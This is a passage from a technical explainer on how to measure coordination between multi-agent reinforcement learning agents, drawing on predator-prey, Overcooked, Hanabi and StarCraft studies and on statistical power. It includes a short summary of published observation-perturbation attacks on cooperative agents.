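An experimenter can also leave the agent's view unaltered and give it a different partner, such as one that moves at random. If the agent does much better with its usual partner, the two may be coordinating, or the new partner may just be bad at hunting.

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026, preprint) measures coordination between two predators hunting two prey on a grid. A predator can capture prey alone, so the two can hunt together but don't have to.

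### Independent and central learners

The agents learn by Q-learning, which uses a table of the future reward expected from each action in each situation. In independent Q-learning, each agent has its own table, while in central Q-learning, a team shares one table with a value for every combination of its members' actions. For two predators with five moves each, an independent table has five entries per situation and a central one has 25.

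A central table could help predators coordinate because it can record that a trap works when one goes left and the other goes right. An independent learner only learns how well going left has worked on average, whatever its partner was doing. This advantage of the central table might matter most when predators are too slow or tired to catch prey by themselves.

To test this, Atif and colleagues tried all four pairings of independent and central learning for predators and prey, under different limits on speed and stamina. They used a 5×5 and an 8×8 grid, with ten random seeds per condition and 200,000 training episodes per run. They used seven measures of coordination and fixed their predictions for the main one in advance. With so many measures and conditions, at least one comparison would probably have favoured central learning by chance.

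Central learning made both predators and prey do worse on both grids, and centrally trained predators coordinated no more than independent ones. Its one benefit was on the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, where predators that acted on the best combination in the table cut capture time by 42%. Doing so never helped on the large grid, where, in most cases, the predators had never tried the best combination during training.

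Four agents can be arranged in about 43 times as many ways on the 8×8 grid as on the 5×5 grid (64⁴, or about 16.8 million, compared with 25⁴, or 390,625), before counting stamina. But the agents trained for the same number of episodes on both grids.

In an arrangement that never came up in training, every action still has its starting value, so they all tie. A programming default, such as taking the first action on the list, then determines where the predator goes. Atif and colleagues found that such a default determined which learning method won on the large grid, even though the agents had passed a check that they had learned.

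An earlier version of the preprint shows why coordination needs to be measured separately. On the 8×8 grid with equal speeds, independently trained predators took 24.9 steps per episode against independently trained prey and 113.2 against centrally trained prey. That version attributed the difference to a breakdown in the predators' coordination. But the predators used the same learning method in both cases, and prey that were better at escaping would also make the chase longer.

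### When a pair beats its parts

One of the seven measures shows whether a trained pair achieves more than its members' separate contributions would suggest. In a hypothetical example, two predators moving at random make 0.02 captures per step, the trained pair makes 0.10, and each trained predator makes 0.05 when its partner moves at random.

The pair gains 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 over the random pair. Each predator by itself gains 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the separate gains add up to 0.06. The excess is 0.02 captures per step. In general,

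E = (J_AB − J₀) − (J_A − J₀) − (J_B − J₀) = J_AB − J_A − J_B + J₀,

where J_AB is the score of the trained pair, J_A and J_B are the scores of each trained agent with a random partner, and J₀ is the score of two random agents.

The three teams from the first section, which score 1 for going to different stations, show how E differs from the reward drop D:

| Team | J_AB | J_A | J_B | J₀ | E | D |
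|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: A picks at random, B takes the other station | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two: A always left, B always right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three: both pick at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only team one coordinates, yet its excess E is zero because B watches whatever partner it has and avoids a random partner as easily as it avoids A. Neither agent in team two watches the other, but E is 0.5 because their fixed convention works only if both follow it. E measures how well the two policies fit together, not whether either agent responds to the other.

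Zero excess can also hide coordination when a team's score has a maximum. Suppose each trained predator catches a prey in half of the episodes when its partner moves at random, and two random predators never catch it. If the trained predators hunt separately and their successes are independent, they catch it in 75% of episodes, and E is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. If they learn to trap the prey together and catch it every time, E rises only to 0, so zero indicates coordination in this example.

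*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* uses the same formula with untrained agents in place of random ones. In a navigation task, one type of team improved its return by 1.07 during training. But when the researchers paired one trained member with an untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than that of two untrained agents. The team's improvement therefore came from the partner's learning and from how well the two trained policies worked together.

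Atif and colleagues also measured how strongly the predators' moves depended on each other. That measure was unsuitable because it rises when both predators react to the same situation. Instantaneous coordination has the same common-cause problem, which is hard to avoid in a game where every agent can see the whole grid.

### Replacing a partner changes two things

Replacing an agent's partner changes both what the agent observes and what gets done in the world, while perturbing the cue changes only what the agent observes. Suppose a kitchen team earns 60 points when one cook carries tomatoes and the other serves soup. If a random cook replaces the carrier, the team earns 10. If the real carrier stays but the cook serving soup sees the random cook's recorded movements instead, the team earns 58.

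Most of the 50 points lost with the random cook come from the missing tomatoes, and at most a few come from what the waiter sees. If the score with the false view had been 15, the waiter would seem to need accurate information about the carrier, unless the recorded movements were strange enough to disrupt its policy.

The choice of substitute matters too. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, considered three ways to take an agent out of a team:

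- The agent acts at random. It may get in the way, or occasionally help by accident.
- The agent does nothing. It causes less disorder, but it may still block a path.
- The agent takes the actions of another trained teammate, ideally one with the same role. It may remain useful, so the team may lose less.

Heuillet and colleagues used the Shapley value to measure each agent's contribution to the joint reward. It averages how much an agent adds to every possible group of its teammates. In the example with 0.10 captures per step, a predator adds 0.03 to a random partner and 0.05 to a trained one, so its Shapley value is 0.04. The two predators' values add up to the pair's whole gain of 0.08. This total includes the excess of 0.02, split equally between the predators, so a reader can't tell from the values alone that there was any excess.

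Even a competent substitute can produce a misleading result. In the small Cramped Room kitchen, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* tested agents trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. They scored 18.5 points with their usual partners and an average of 3.0 with ten unfamiliar ones. This drop could be misread as evidence that the agents had relied on watching their usual partners.

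But untrained agents earned about 12.8 points with the same ten partners. With the two scripted partners, which could make and deliver soup by themselves, untrained agents earned about 63.5 points and trained agents earned 11.5. The trained agents and their new partners spent 28% of steps colliding or blocking each other, compared with about 10% for untrained agents. An agent that followed a fixed route without looking at anyone could cause the same collisions and blocking.

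### Swapping partners partway through an episode

Partner replacement is more informative when an agent has to treat some competent partners differently from others. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* describes such a test in Overcooked. The trained agent can tell its partner either to put ingredients in the pot or to serve soup. Partners differ in how fast they do each job, and the agent has to learn this by working with them.

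In one experiment, the agent spent the first 300 steps with a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that had the opposite strengths, without resetting the game or the agent's memory. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens they tested. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients and the second to serving.

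The changed assignments are better evidence than the recovery in production because they show the agent responding to its particular partner in a way that should help the team. A drop in reward after a switch could simply mean that the new partner was worse.

To test this ability, an experimenter could replace the agent's memory with one recorded alongside a partner with the opposite strengths. If the agent then gave its actual partner the wrong job and the team made less soup, the agent must have been using what it remembered. Falsifying the partner's position at a single step would reveal little, because no single observation contains the partner's speed. The paper proposes a related experiment in which memory carries over between episodes, to see whether an agent adapts faster to a partner it has met before.

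The researchers also trained agents that could not direct their partners. Linear models recovered the partner's speeds less accurately from these agents' memories than from the memories of agents that could direct their partners, or even of agents trained with only one partner. Agents stored more of this information when they could use it to assign work, and exposure to many partners was evidently not enough by itself.

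Another experiment removed the partner from view. These "blind" agents observed only their own grid cell, including their location, orientation and what they were holding. Their partners ranged from reliable to erratic. Agents with memory that had trained with a variety of partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Those trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08.

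Blind agents can't see their partner directly, so there is no view of it to falsify, but they can still learn about it from the results of its work. An agent that expects soup and finds none ready learns something about its partner's competence. A team could therefore coordinate and still show no drop in reward under a perturbation test. But the comparison doesn't prove that the blind agents adjusted to each partner, because training with erratic partners may have given them habits that work with almost anyone.

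### Effects that pass through a partner's learning

The reward-drop test freezes the policies, so it shows only how agents respond to each other during play. During training, agents also affect what their partners learn. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* isolates this influence by making copies of a training run and changing one agent's behaviour in opposite directions.

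For 928 steps, the agent slightly favours some actions in one copy and avoids them in another, while its own learning is paused. It then goes back to its previous policy and learns for another 928 steps with a frozen partner. Finally, the researchers measure how far its action probabilities differ between the two copies, relative to the original change. They repeat this under three conditions:

- Live: the partner learns from the changed behaviour and keeps what it has learned.
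- Frozen: the partner does not learn while the behaviour is changed.
- Restored: the partner learns, but the researchers give it back its old weights before the agent resumes learning.

The agent starts the last stage from the same point every time, so any difference between the live and restored conditions must result from the partner's new weights. The partner enters that stage with the same weights in the frozen and restored conditions, so agreement between those two is mainly a check that the researchers restored everything correctly.

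The experiment compared MAPPO with Disco103, a learning rule that another program had discovered in single-agent games. The response through the partner, measured in action shifts rather than reward, was smaller for Disco103, by 23% of the original change in one task and 33% in another. Measuring the response early in training did not improve predictions of how well the agents would later do with unfamiliar partners.

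In a separate control, the partner keeps learning throughout, but from its own copy of the game. In a flocking task where one agent can shelter the other from the wind, Disco103 teams averaged a return of 0.31 over training when the partner learned alongside the agent, and −0.44 when it learned in its own copy. The paper links the gap to the physical effect of one agent on the other, and the gap grew as the researchers made the sheltering stronger.

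Even with no sheltering, however, the averages were 0.30 and −0.17, so physical coupling can't explain the whole gap. A partner that learned in a separate game may also have picked up habits that didn't suit this agent.

### What a missing drop means

In any of these tests, the number of training runs usually matters more than the number of episodes for judging whether a difference is more than chance, because each run can settle on a different way of working. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* evaluated 165,888 episodes in its analysis of the kitchen agents but treats its 12 sets of training runs as the sample.

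A handful of runs can easily mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, in which only the random seed varied. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups appeared to differ significantly, with p = 0.0016. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.)

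Pairing removes some of this variation. The experimenter tests each trained team with both the true and the false cue and calculates that team's drop in reward. If the cue makes no difference, each team's score is as likely to rise as to fall. The chance that ten teams all change in the same direction is then 2/2¹⁰, or 0.00195.

The lowest p-value that a two-sided signed-rank test on ten paired differences can give is 0.00195. The earlier version of the study by Atif and colleagues reports this value for the difference in episode length between teams using only independent learning and teams using only central learning. It reports the same value under three speed conditions, where the differences were 23.7, 22.7 and 19.8 steps. The value indicates that all ten seeds differed in the same direction, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

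With five pairs, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so a study with five training runs could never reach the usual 0.05 threshold with this kind of test, however large the drop. If the experimenter had committed in advance to testing only for a drop, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.031.

Testing many cues creates the opposite problem. The kitchen agents' five partner concepts can be falsified in 31 combinations. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be an 80% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

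The Holm correction deals with this by ordering the p-values from lowest to highest. With three tests, the lowest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. For p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first result counts as significant. With 31 tests, the lowest would have to be below 0.0016, which requires at least eleven pairs with this kind of test.

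Researchers should also decide in advance how small a drop would still matter, because that determines how many runs they need. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds relates to the risks of finding a false effect and of missing a real one. For two separately trained groups, a standard approximation is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²,

where n is the number of runs in each group, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants allow a 5% risk of a false positive and give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ.

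*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to the training of language models, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per group, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes about 99. Testing each team with both the true and false cues can reduce these numbers considerably. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 across teams, detecting the 2-point difference takes only about 20 teams.

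A non-significant result is therefore not evidence of independence unless the test could have detected a drop that matters. A 95% confidence interval, which gives a range of effects compatible with the data, makes this easier to judge. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* estimates how much more Disco103 benefited than MAPPO from a partner that learned alongside it:

| Task | Estimated difference | 95% interval | p after Holm correction |
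|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking in wind | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Passing through a gap together | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Navigation | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.08 | 0.87 |

Neither the gap result nor the navigation result is significant after correction. In navigation, the interval excludes any benefit larger than about 0.08, roughly a tenth of the effect in flocking. For the gap, the data are compatible with a benefit more than half as large as in flocking, so the result is inconclusive.

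The same reasoning applies to a drop in reward. Suppose an experimenter using the kitchen task decides that losing 10 points per episode, half the reward for delivering a soup, would matter. An interval for the drop of −2 to 4 points would rule out a loss that large for the cue and replacement value used. An interval of −2 to 20 also includes zero, but it would not rule out that loss.

The finding that centrally trained predators coordinated no more than independent ones also depends on the task. When either predator can catch prey alone, the predators have little incentive to learn teamwork under either learning method. Atif and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison in a game where neither predator can catch prey alone.

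## An audit of 37 benchmark tasks: coordination that the test can miss

Most experiments on what agents respond to cover one or two games, but Tessera and colleagues applied the same measurements to 37 cooperative benchmark tasks. They recorded trained teams at play, without falsifying partner cues, and estimated how closely each agent's actions depended on its observations, its memory and its teammates. Their results help explain how a team can work together and still lose little or no reward when an experimenter falsifies one agent's view of another.

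The tasks include MPE, where simple particles move around a plane and sometimes send messages, and SMAX, a simplified form of StarCraft combat. In MaBrax, several agents each control some joints of one simulated robot. The rest are the card game Hanabi and two versions of Overcooked.

The researchers trained ten teams in each setup. Most tasks had four setups, because the agents learned either separately (IPPO) or with a shared estimate of future reward (MAPPO), and their networks either had memory or didn't. In the first version of Overcooked, every agent sees the whole kitchen, which makes the shared estimate redundant, so that task had only two setups.

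### Measuring dependence

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Conditional mutual information measures how much it still reveals to someone who already knows a third:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂( p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ).

Suppose two agents, A and B, go left or right at each step. A light shows one of the two directions at random, and both agents follow it. Each agent's action completely reveals the other's, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But conditioning on the light removes its effect as a common cause. Anyone who has seen the light already knows both actions, so the conditional mutual information given the light is 0. If A tossed a coin instead and B copied A, both values would be 1 bit.

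The audit's four main measures differ in what they compare and what they treat as already known:

| Measure | What it compares | What it treats as known |
|---|---|---|
| History–action relevance | An agent's history and its own action | The agent's current observation |
| Private information flow | A's history and current observation, and B's action | B's history and current observation |
| Action–action coupling | A's and B's actions at the same step | Both agents' current observations |
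| Directed action information | A's history up to the previous step, and B's action | B's history up to the previous step |

Tessera and colleagues divide each result by the uncertainty that remains about the action, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

Agents that act at the same moment can't react to each other's choice, so action–action coupling must come from something earlier. A fixed convention can produce either the highest coupling score or the lowest. Suppose A goes left on odd steps and right on even ones, while B does the opposite. Neither can see the other, but each remembers its own last move. The coupling is 1, although false information about the partner wouldn't change what either agent does. If A always went left and B always went right, the coupling would be 0, because a constant action leaves no uncertainty to explain.

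Directed action information is 0 for both of these teams, since B's own past already predicts its next move. The measure can detect influence that passes through the environment. If A puts a tomato in the pot and B responds to the fuller pot one step later, A's history helps predict B's action. But the measure could also be positive if A merely saw something before B did. The audit's decision rule treats a high value as a sign of causal influence, though Tessera and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their measures show statistical dependence, not causation.

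### Dependence and usefulness

| Tasks | Number | Memory raises reward | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
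| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Ten tasks showed influence over time without same-step coupling. Four showed same-step coupling without influence over time, including three of the five Overcooked V1 kitchens, where Tessera and colleagues suspect the agents follow rigid conventions about who stands where.

The agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 tasks, but in only 16 did agents with a memory earn significantly more than agents without one. Actions can depend on history without that dependence being useful, just as a perturbation can shift actions without causing a drop in reward.

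However, the reward comparison also reflects how well each type of network learned. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen of Overcooked V1, teams with memory earned a median of 220 points less than teams without it. The kitchen is fully visible, so memory can't have been necessary, but a loss that large suggests that the networks with memory trained badly. In other tasks, poor training could have hidden a real benefit from memory.

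Private information flow appeared in 20% of the V1 kitchens and 82% of the V2 kitchens. The designers of V2 deliberately hid information from some of the cooks, so Tessera and colleagues take the increase as confirmation that the measure works.

### How easily noise could pass

Estimates of mutual information from limited data are usually above zero even when the variables are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated every measure. A value counts as real if it exceeds the mean of its shuffled results. The audit's software package, *dec-pomdp-diagnostics*, describes the same rule. The paper's appendix gives confidence intervals for the individual values but applies no stricter threshold.

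If a measure contains nothing but noise, it will exceed the mean of its baseline about half the time. The audit also takes the highest value across the agents, then across the training setups. With four independent setups, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94.

The paper calls its procedure conservative because it declares a property absent only if no agent in any setup shows it. The procedure is therefore lenient about declaring a property present, since one agent in one setup is enough.

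Noise of this kind can't account for all the results, because it would have produced same-step coupling in nearly every task. The audit found it in 24 of 37 tasks and in none of the newer SMAX maps. But the rule complicates comparisons between tasks. Overcooked V2 had four setups and V1 had two, so V2 had twice as many chances to pass. If two setups give a 20% chance of passing, four independent ones would give 1 − 0.8², or 36%. This is well short of 82%, so the extra setups probably don't explain the whole increase.

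A stricter rule would require a value to exceed 98.75% of the shuffled results. Noise would then have about a 5% chance of passing in at least one of four setups, so roughly two of the 37 tasks would be expected to pass by chance on each measure.

A second problem, which a higher threshold would not fix, is that the audit's estimators compare moments when the observations were similar but not necessarily identical. Suppose two agents both follow the light, but the researcher's record of it is wrong in 10% of steps. The conditional mutual information between their actions is 0.47 bits given the record, but 0 given the light itself. Shuffling the actions breaks their link to the light as well as to each other, so the baseline stays near zero and the false result easily exceeds it. Swapping actions only between moments with similar observations would give a fairer baseline.

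The agents without memory show that errors of this kind may be large. Their actions depend only on the current observation, so their true history–action relevance, private information flow and same-step coupling are all zero. Yet in a MaBrax task with a four-legged robot, IPPO agents without memory had estimates of 0.46 for history–action relevance and 0.50 for private information flow, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for IPPO agents with memory. In the Overcooked V1 kitchens, agents without memory scored 0.10 to 0.17 on history–action relevance, and their estimated same-step coupling was at least as high as that of agents with memory.

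A more basic problem with private information flow is that it would be zero for every team whose agents act separately, with or without memory, if it were computed from complete histories with a perfect estimator. This is because B's own history and current observation determine its action probabilities. The positive values must therefore come from incomplete summaries of B's history or from estimation error. The increase from V1 to V2 may still reflect a real difference between the kitchens, but it doesn't show that B acted on information that only A had.

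### Adding noise to everything an agent sees

Tessera and colleagues also ran one perturbation experiment, using agents without memory in two MPE tasks. In Simple Spread, agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages. In Simple Reference, each of two agents sees the other's goal and can send messages about it.

The researchers added random noise to every number in the agents' observations, with a standard deviation of up to half that number's normal standard deviation. Even at the highest noise level, the true signal had four times the variance of the noise. Of the two tasks tested, reward fell more in Simple Spread, where the agents' actions were more closely related to their observations. This fits the researchers' prediction, but any other difference between the two tasks could also explain it.

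The experiment also can't show whether the agents depended on each other. An agent in Simple Spread needs to find a landmark, and it may also need to notice whether a teammate has taken it. Suppose noise on the landmarks alone lowers the team's reward by 8 points and noise on the teammates alone lowers it by 1. Noise on both might lower it by about 9, and a researcher who saw only that total couldn't tell how little of it came from the noise on the teammates. A team in which each agent always went to its own landmark would lose reward too, because each agent would have trouble finding its landmark.

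Replacing only the teammates' positions, with values from recorded play, would isolate the partner cue.

### Conventions that agents follow without watching

When agents coordinate through a fixed convention, perturbing what they see of each other doesn't reduce their reward, even if the partner cue is well isolated. This happened with the two agents that always went to different stations. Researchers usually expose conventions through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

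*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They earn the lever's value if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on a 1-point lever and earn the full point every time. Agents from different runs usually settle on different levers, and two players who pick among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The players never observe each other, so an experimenter has no observation of the partner to perturb.

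Other-Play is a training method that discourages such conventions. The agent trains with a partner whose labels change at random, and its policy π₁ maximises

E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where π₂ is the partner's policy and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. The nine equal levers are interchangeable, so agreeing on one of them no longer helps. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can identify, and separately trained Other-Play agents all chose it.

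The same researchers tested agents in Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints about the cards they can't see. The maximum score is 25.

| Training method | With its own partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
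| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One standard agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card". These agents responded to each other's hints, so falsifying one would probably have caused a large drop in reward. Poor cross-play can come from a shared code as well as from fixed roles, and an experimenter needs both the cross-play and perturbation tests to tell which is the cause.

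Other-Play can still leave some arbitrary choices. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that several incompatible policies can be equally good by Other-Play's standard, and separate runs may produce different ones.

Agents may do poorly in cross-play simply because a new partner leads them into situations they never met in training, rather than because of a convention. *OvercookedV2* tested how much this matters by starting training episodes from a wider range of situations, collected while different policies played together. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so separate runs had no chance to develop shared conventions.

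| Overcooked V1 kitchen | Standard: own partner | Standard: new partners | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

In Forced Coordination, the gap between own and new partners shrank from 61 points to 8, so unfamiliar situations explain most of the original gap. The paper draws the same conclusion for Overcooked V1 as a whole, but in Coordination Ring the gap fell only from 118 points to 71. Conventions could account for much of the remaining gap.

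The relabelling in Other-Play suggests a more controlled test for tasks with a suitable symmetry. The experimenter would reverse the old partner instead of finding a new one. In the station game, the reversed version of "always right" is "always left". The partner is as skilled as before, but the team's score falls from 1 to 0. An agent that watches its partner and takes the other station would lose nothing. In a larger game, the experimenter would still need to check that the reversed partner hadn't put the agent in unfamiliar situations.

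### Coordination through what a partner leaves behind

Agents can also respond to each other without looking at each other. In some OvercookedV2 kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe to make. In trained pairs, that cook often signaled the recipe by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest such kitchen, agents averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with new ones (scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points). Varying the starting states raised the average with new partners only to −17, so unfamiliar situations explain little of this failure.

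The second cook needs to see the counter but may not need to see the first cook. Falsifying the first cook's position could therefore leave the score unchanged, while falsifying the ingredient would lead the second cook to make the wrong soup. Signals on a counter might also help explain why memory brought no measurable benefit in V2, since the ingredient stays in view and the cook doesn't have to remember it.

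Ordinary work can have the same effect as a deliberate signal. In a kitchen from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), one cook can reach only the tomatoes and plates, and the other can reach only the pots and the delivery point. The first puts a new item on the table whenever there is room, so the second has to clear items away in time. Each can do its part by watching the table, without watching the other cook, and a half-filled pot can guide them in the same way.

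Falsifying everything about the pot would also disrupt a cook that works alone, so the experimenter should falsify only the changes that the partner made:

1. Record which cook causes each change to the pots and counters.
2. When the partner adds a tomato, keep it out of the other cook's view for ten steps. Show the cook's own tomatoes immediately.
3. Measure the reward drop, and compare it with the drop from falsifying the partner's position.

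A cook that uses its own pot would lose nothing by seeing its partner's tomato late. A cook that shares a pot might fetch a tomato that no longer fits, or bring the dish too late. This dependence counts as coordination even though the cook would have responded the same way whoever had filled the pot. Delaying the cook's view of the tomato is safer than hiding it permanently, which could leave the cook trying to fill a full pot for the rest of the episode.

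An experimenter could also work out beforehand which cues should matter. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that identifies what an agent needs to know about its partner to coordinate optimally, and applies it to Overcooked. In the paper's driving example, a driver needs to know which side of the road others use, but not the fine details of how they accelerate.

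## StarCraft teams: showing teammates different versions of the same cue

Agents can fit their actions together without observing each other if they react in the same way to a public cue. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, has many such cues. Each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. Units do best by concentrating their fire, which *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) describes as taking enemies down one after another. A badly damaged enemy shoots as hard as a healthy one, so spreading the damage over several enemies leaves them all firing for longer.

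If every unit attacks the enemy with the lowest health, they all choose the same target without watching each other. Falsifying what they see of their teammates might then not hurt the team's performance. The experimenter would have to falsify the enemies' health instead and decide whether all the units should see the same false numbers.

### Perturbations designed to make teammates disagree

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) studied whether an attacker could sabotage a trained team by making its members perceive the same situation differently. Their example is concentrated fire. If each unit sees a slightly different health value for the same enemy, the units may pick different targets.

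The attacker in their study can read the agents' observations and change each number in them slightly, up to a cap, but doesn't know the agents' policies or actions. Teammates usually see overlapping scenes, so a network can learn to predict each agent's observation from the others'. The attacker then looks for small changes that make those predictions as wrong as possible. In a second version, the attacker can't read the observations. It adds fixed patterns of changes, chosen so that the changes to any two agents' inputs are perpendicular vectors.

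Andam and colleagues tested both versions on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in a simulated warehouse, and six StarCraft battles with teams of 5 to 27 units. They froze the policies and ran 50 episodes per condition. For comparison, they tried four kinds of random noise and an attack with full access to the policies.

The version based on predictions performed consistently across the six StarCraft battles. The version based on fixed patterns did not clearly beat random noise in three of them. The paper plots the StarCraft returns in charts without listing the values, but it does list how much longer the food-gathering teams took. In some of these tasks, agents can collect food only if they all act on it at the same moment. The table gives the increase in episode length under the prediction-based attack, with the cap at 0.2:

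| Grid and view | Ordinary task | All agents must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8, full view | 52% | 104% |
| 8×8, limited view | 32% | 139% |
| 10×10, full view | 12% | 23% |
| 10×10, limited view | 14% | 66% |

The attack caused at least 1.9 times as much delay when all the agents had to act together. Disagreement between the agents would produce this pattern, but so would individual mistakes. Suppose each of three agents independently reaches the food in time with probability 0.9. All three then arrive in time with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, even if they agree about where the food is.

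### Disagreement or bad information

An attack that makes agents disagree also gives them false information, and a unit with false information can fail on its own. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an attacker targeted a single StarCraft unit. Under the attacker's direct control, the unit left its team at once, hid until the team was nearly defeated, and then walked towards the enemy. Altering the unit's observations lured it into much the same behaviour. Losing that fighter would have hurt the team however well the remaining units agreed on a target.

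Comparing the attacks with random noise does not separate the two explanations, because giving each agent its own noise also makes teammates see the same enemy slightly differently. In the StarCraft battles, an observation contains between 82 and 285 numbers. Two random vectors of that length, with values equally likely to be positive or negative, are typically within about 3 to 6 degrees of perpendicular. The fixed patterns are exactly perpendicular, so it's not surprising that they sometimes did no better than noise.

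The sizes of the changes differ too. In the StarCraft battles, the fixed patterns change between 61% and 90% of the numbers by the full cap and leave the rest unchanged. Uniform noise changes every number, but by only half the cap on average. Normal noise, whose standard deviation equals the cap, makes larger changes than uniform noise. Since Andam and colleagues report only the most damaging noise at each cap, the size of the changes probably doesn't explain all of the prediction-based attack's advantage.

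One of the four kinds of noise comes close to a useful control. It drifts towards the cap in every number, so agents that all receive it end up with nearly the same shift. But the charts show its effect separately only if it was the most damaging kind. It also wouldn't mislead the units about which enemy is weakest, because adding 0.1 to every enemy's health leaves their order unchanged.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers attacked only some of the agents, chosen either at random or by how well the network could predict their observations from those of their teammates. On average, attacking the most predictable agents lowered the StarCraft return by 6.28% of its normal value more than attacking random ones did. The researchers used the fixed patterns in both cases, so the difference must come from which agents they attacked.

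The agents whose views overlap most with their teammates' views may have mattered more because the team relied on their agreement. Or they may have mattered more because they were in the heaviest fighting, where any mistake does serious damage. Separating these explanations would require a condition in which all the agents received the same false information, and the paper doesn't describe one.

### A matching game with a shared bit

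The following derivation, which is not from any of these studies, shows what that condition would add. Two agents see the same random bit S, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each chooses 0 or 1, and both have learned to copy S.

In task one, the team scores 1 if the two choices match, whatever S is. In task two, each agent earns the team 0.5 for matching the true S, whatever the other agent does. The experimenter replaces one or both copies of S with coin tosses:

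| What the agents see | Task one: match each other | Task two: match the true S |
|---|---|---|
| Both see S | 1 | 1 |
| One sees S, the other a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Each sees a separate coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both see the same coin toss | 1 | 0.5 |

Replacing one copy of the bit with a coin toss lowers performance in both tasks, so it can't show what the bit was for. Replacing both copies with the same toss can. In task one, the loss disappears because the agents only needed to see the same thing. In task two, the loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 because two agents now have the wrong information instead of one.

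The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since the experimenter falsifies two copies in each. This comparison also helps control for the effect of out-of-distribution inputs. In both conditions, each agent sees a coin toss and can't tell from its own input whether its partner sees the same one. An unfamiliar value would therefore disrupt each agent's immediate choice equally in both, although its effect on the team could still differ.

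The total loss from separate false values splits into two parts:

J(true) − J(separate) = [J(true) − J(same)] + [J(same) − J(separate)].

The first part is the loss from false information that everyone shares. The second is the additional loss from teammates having different information. In task one, these losses are 0 and 0.5, and in task two they are 0.5 and 0.

As in the left-or-right game in the first section, following a shared signal is not coordination in the narrower sense, even in task one. If a loss vanishes when both agents see the same false value, this shows that they used the cue to align their actions, but it doesn't show that either agent was watching the other.

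### Correlated equilibrium

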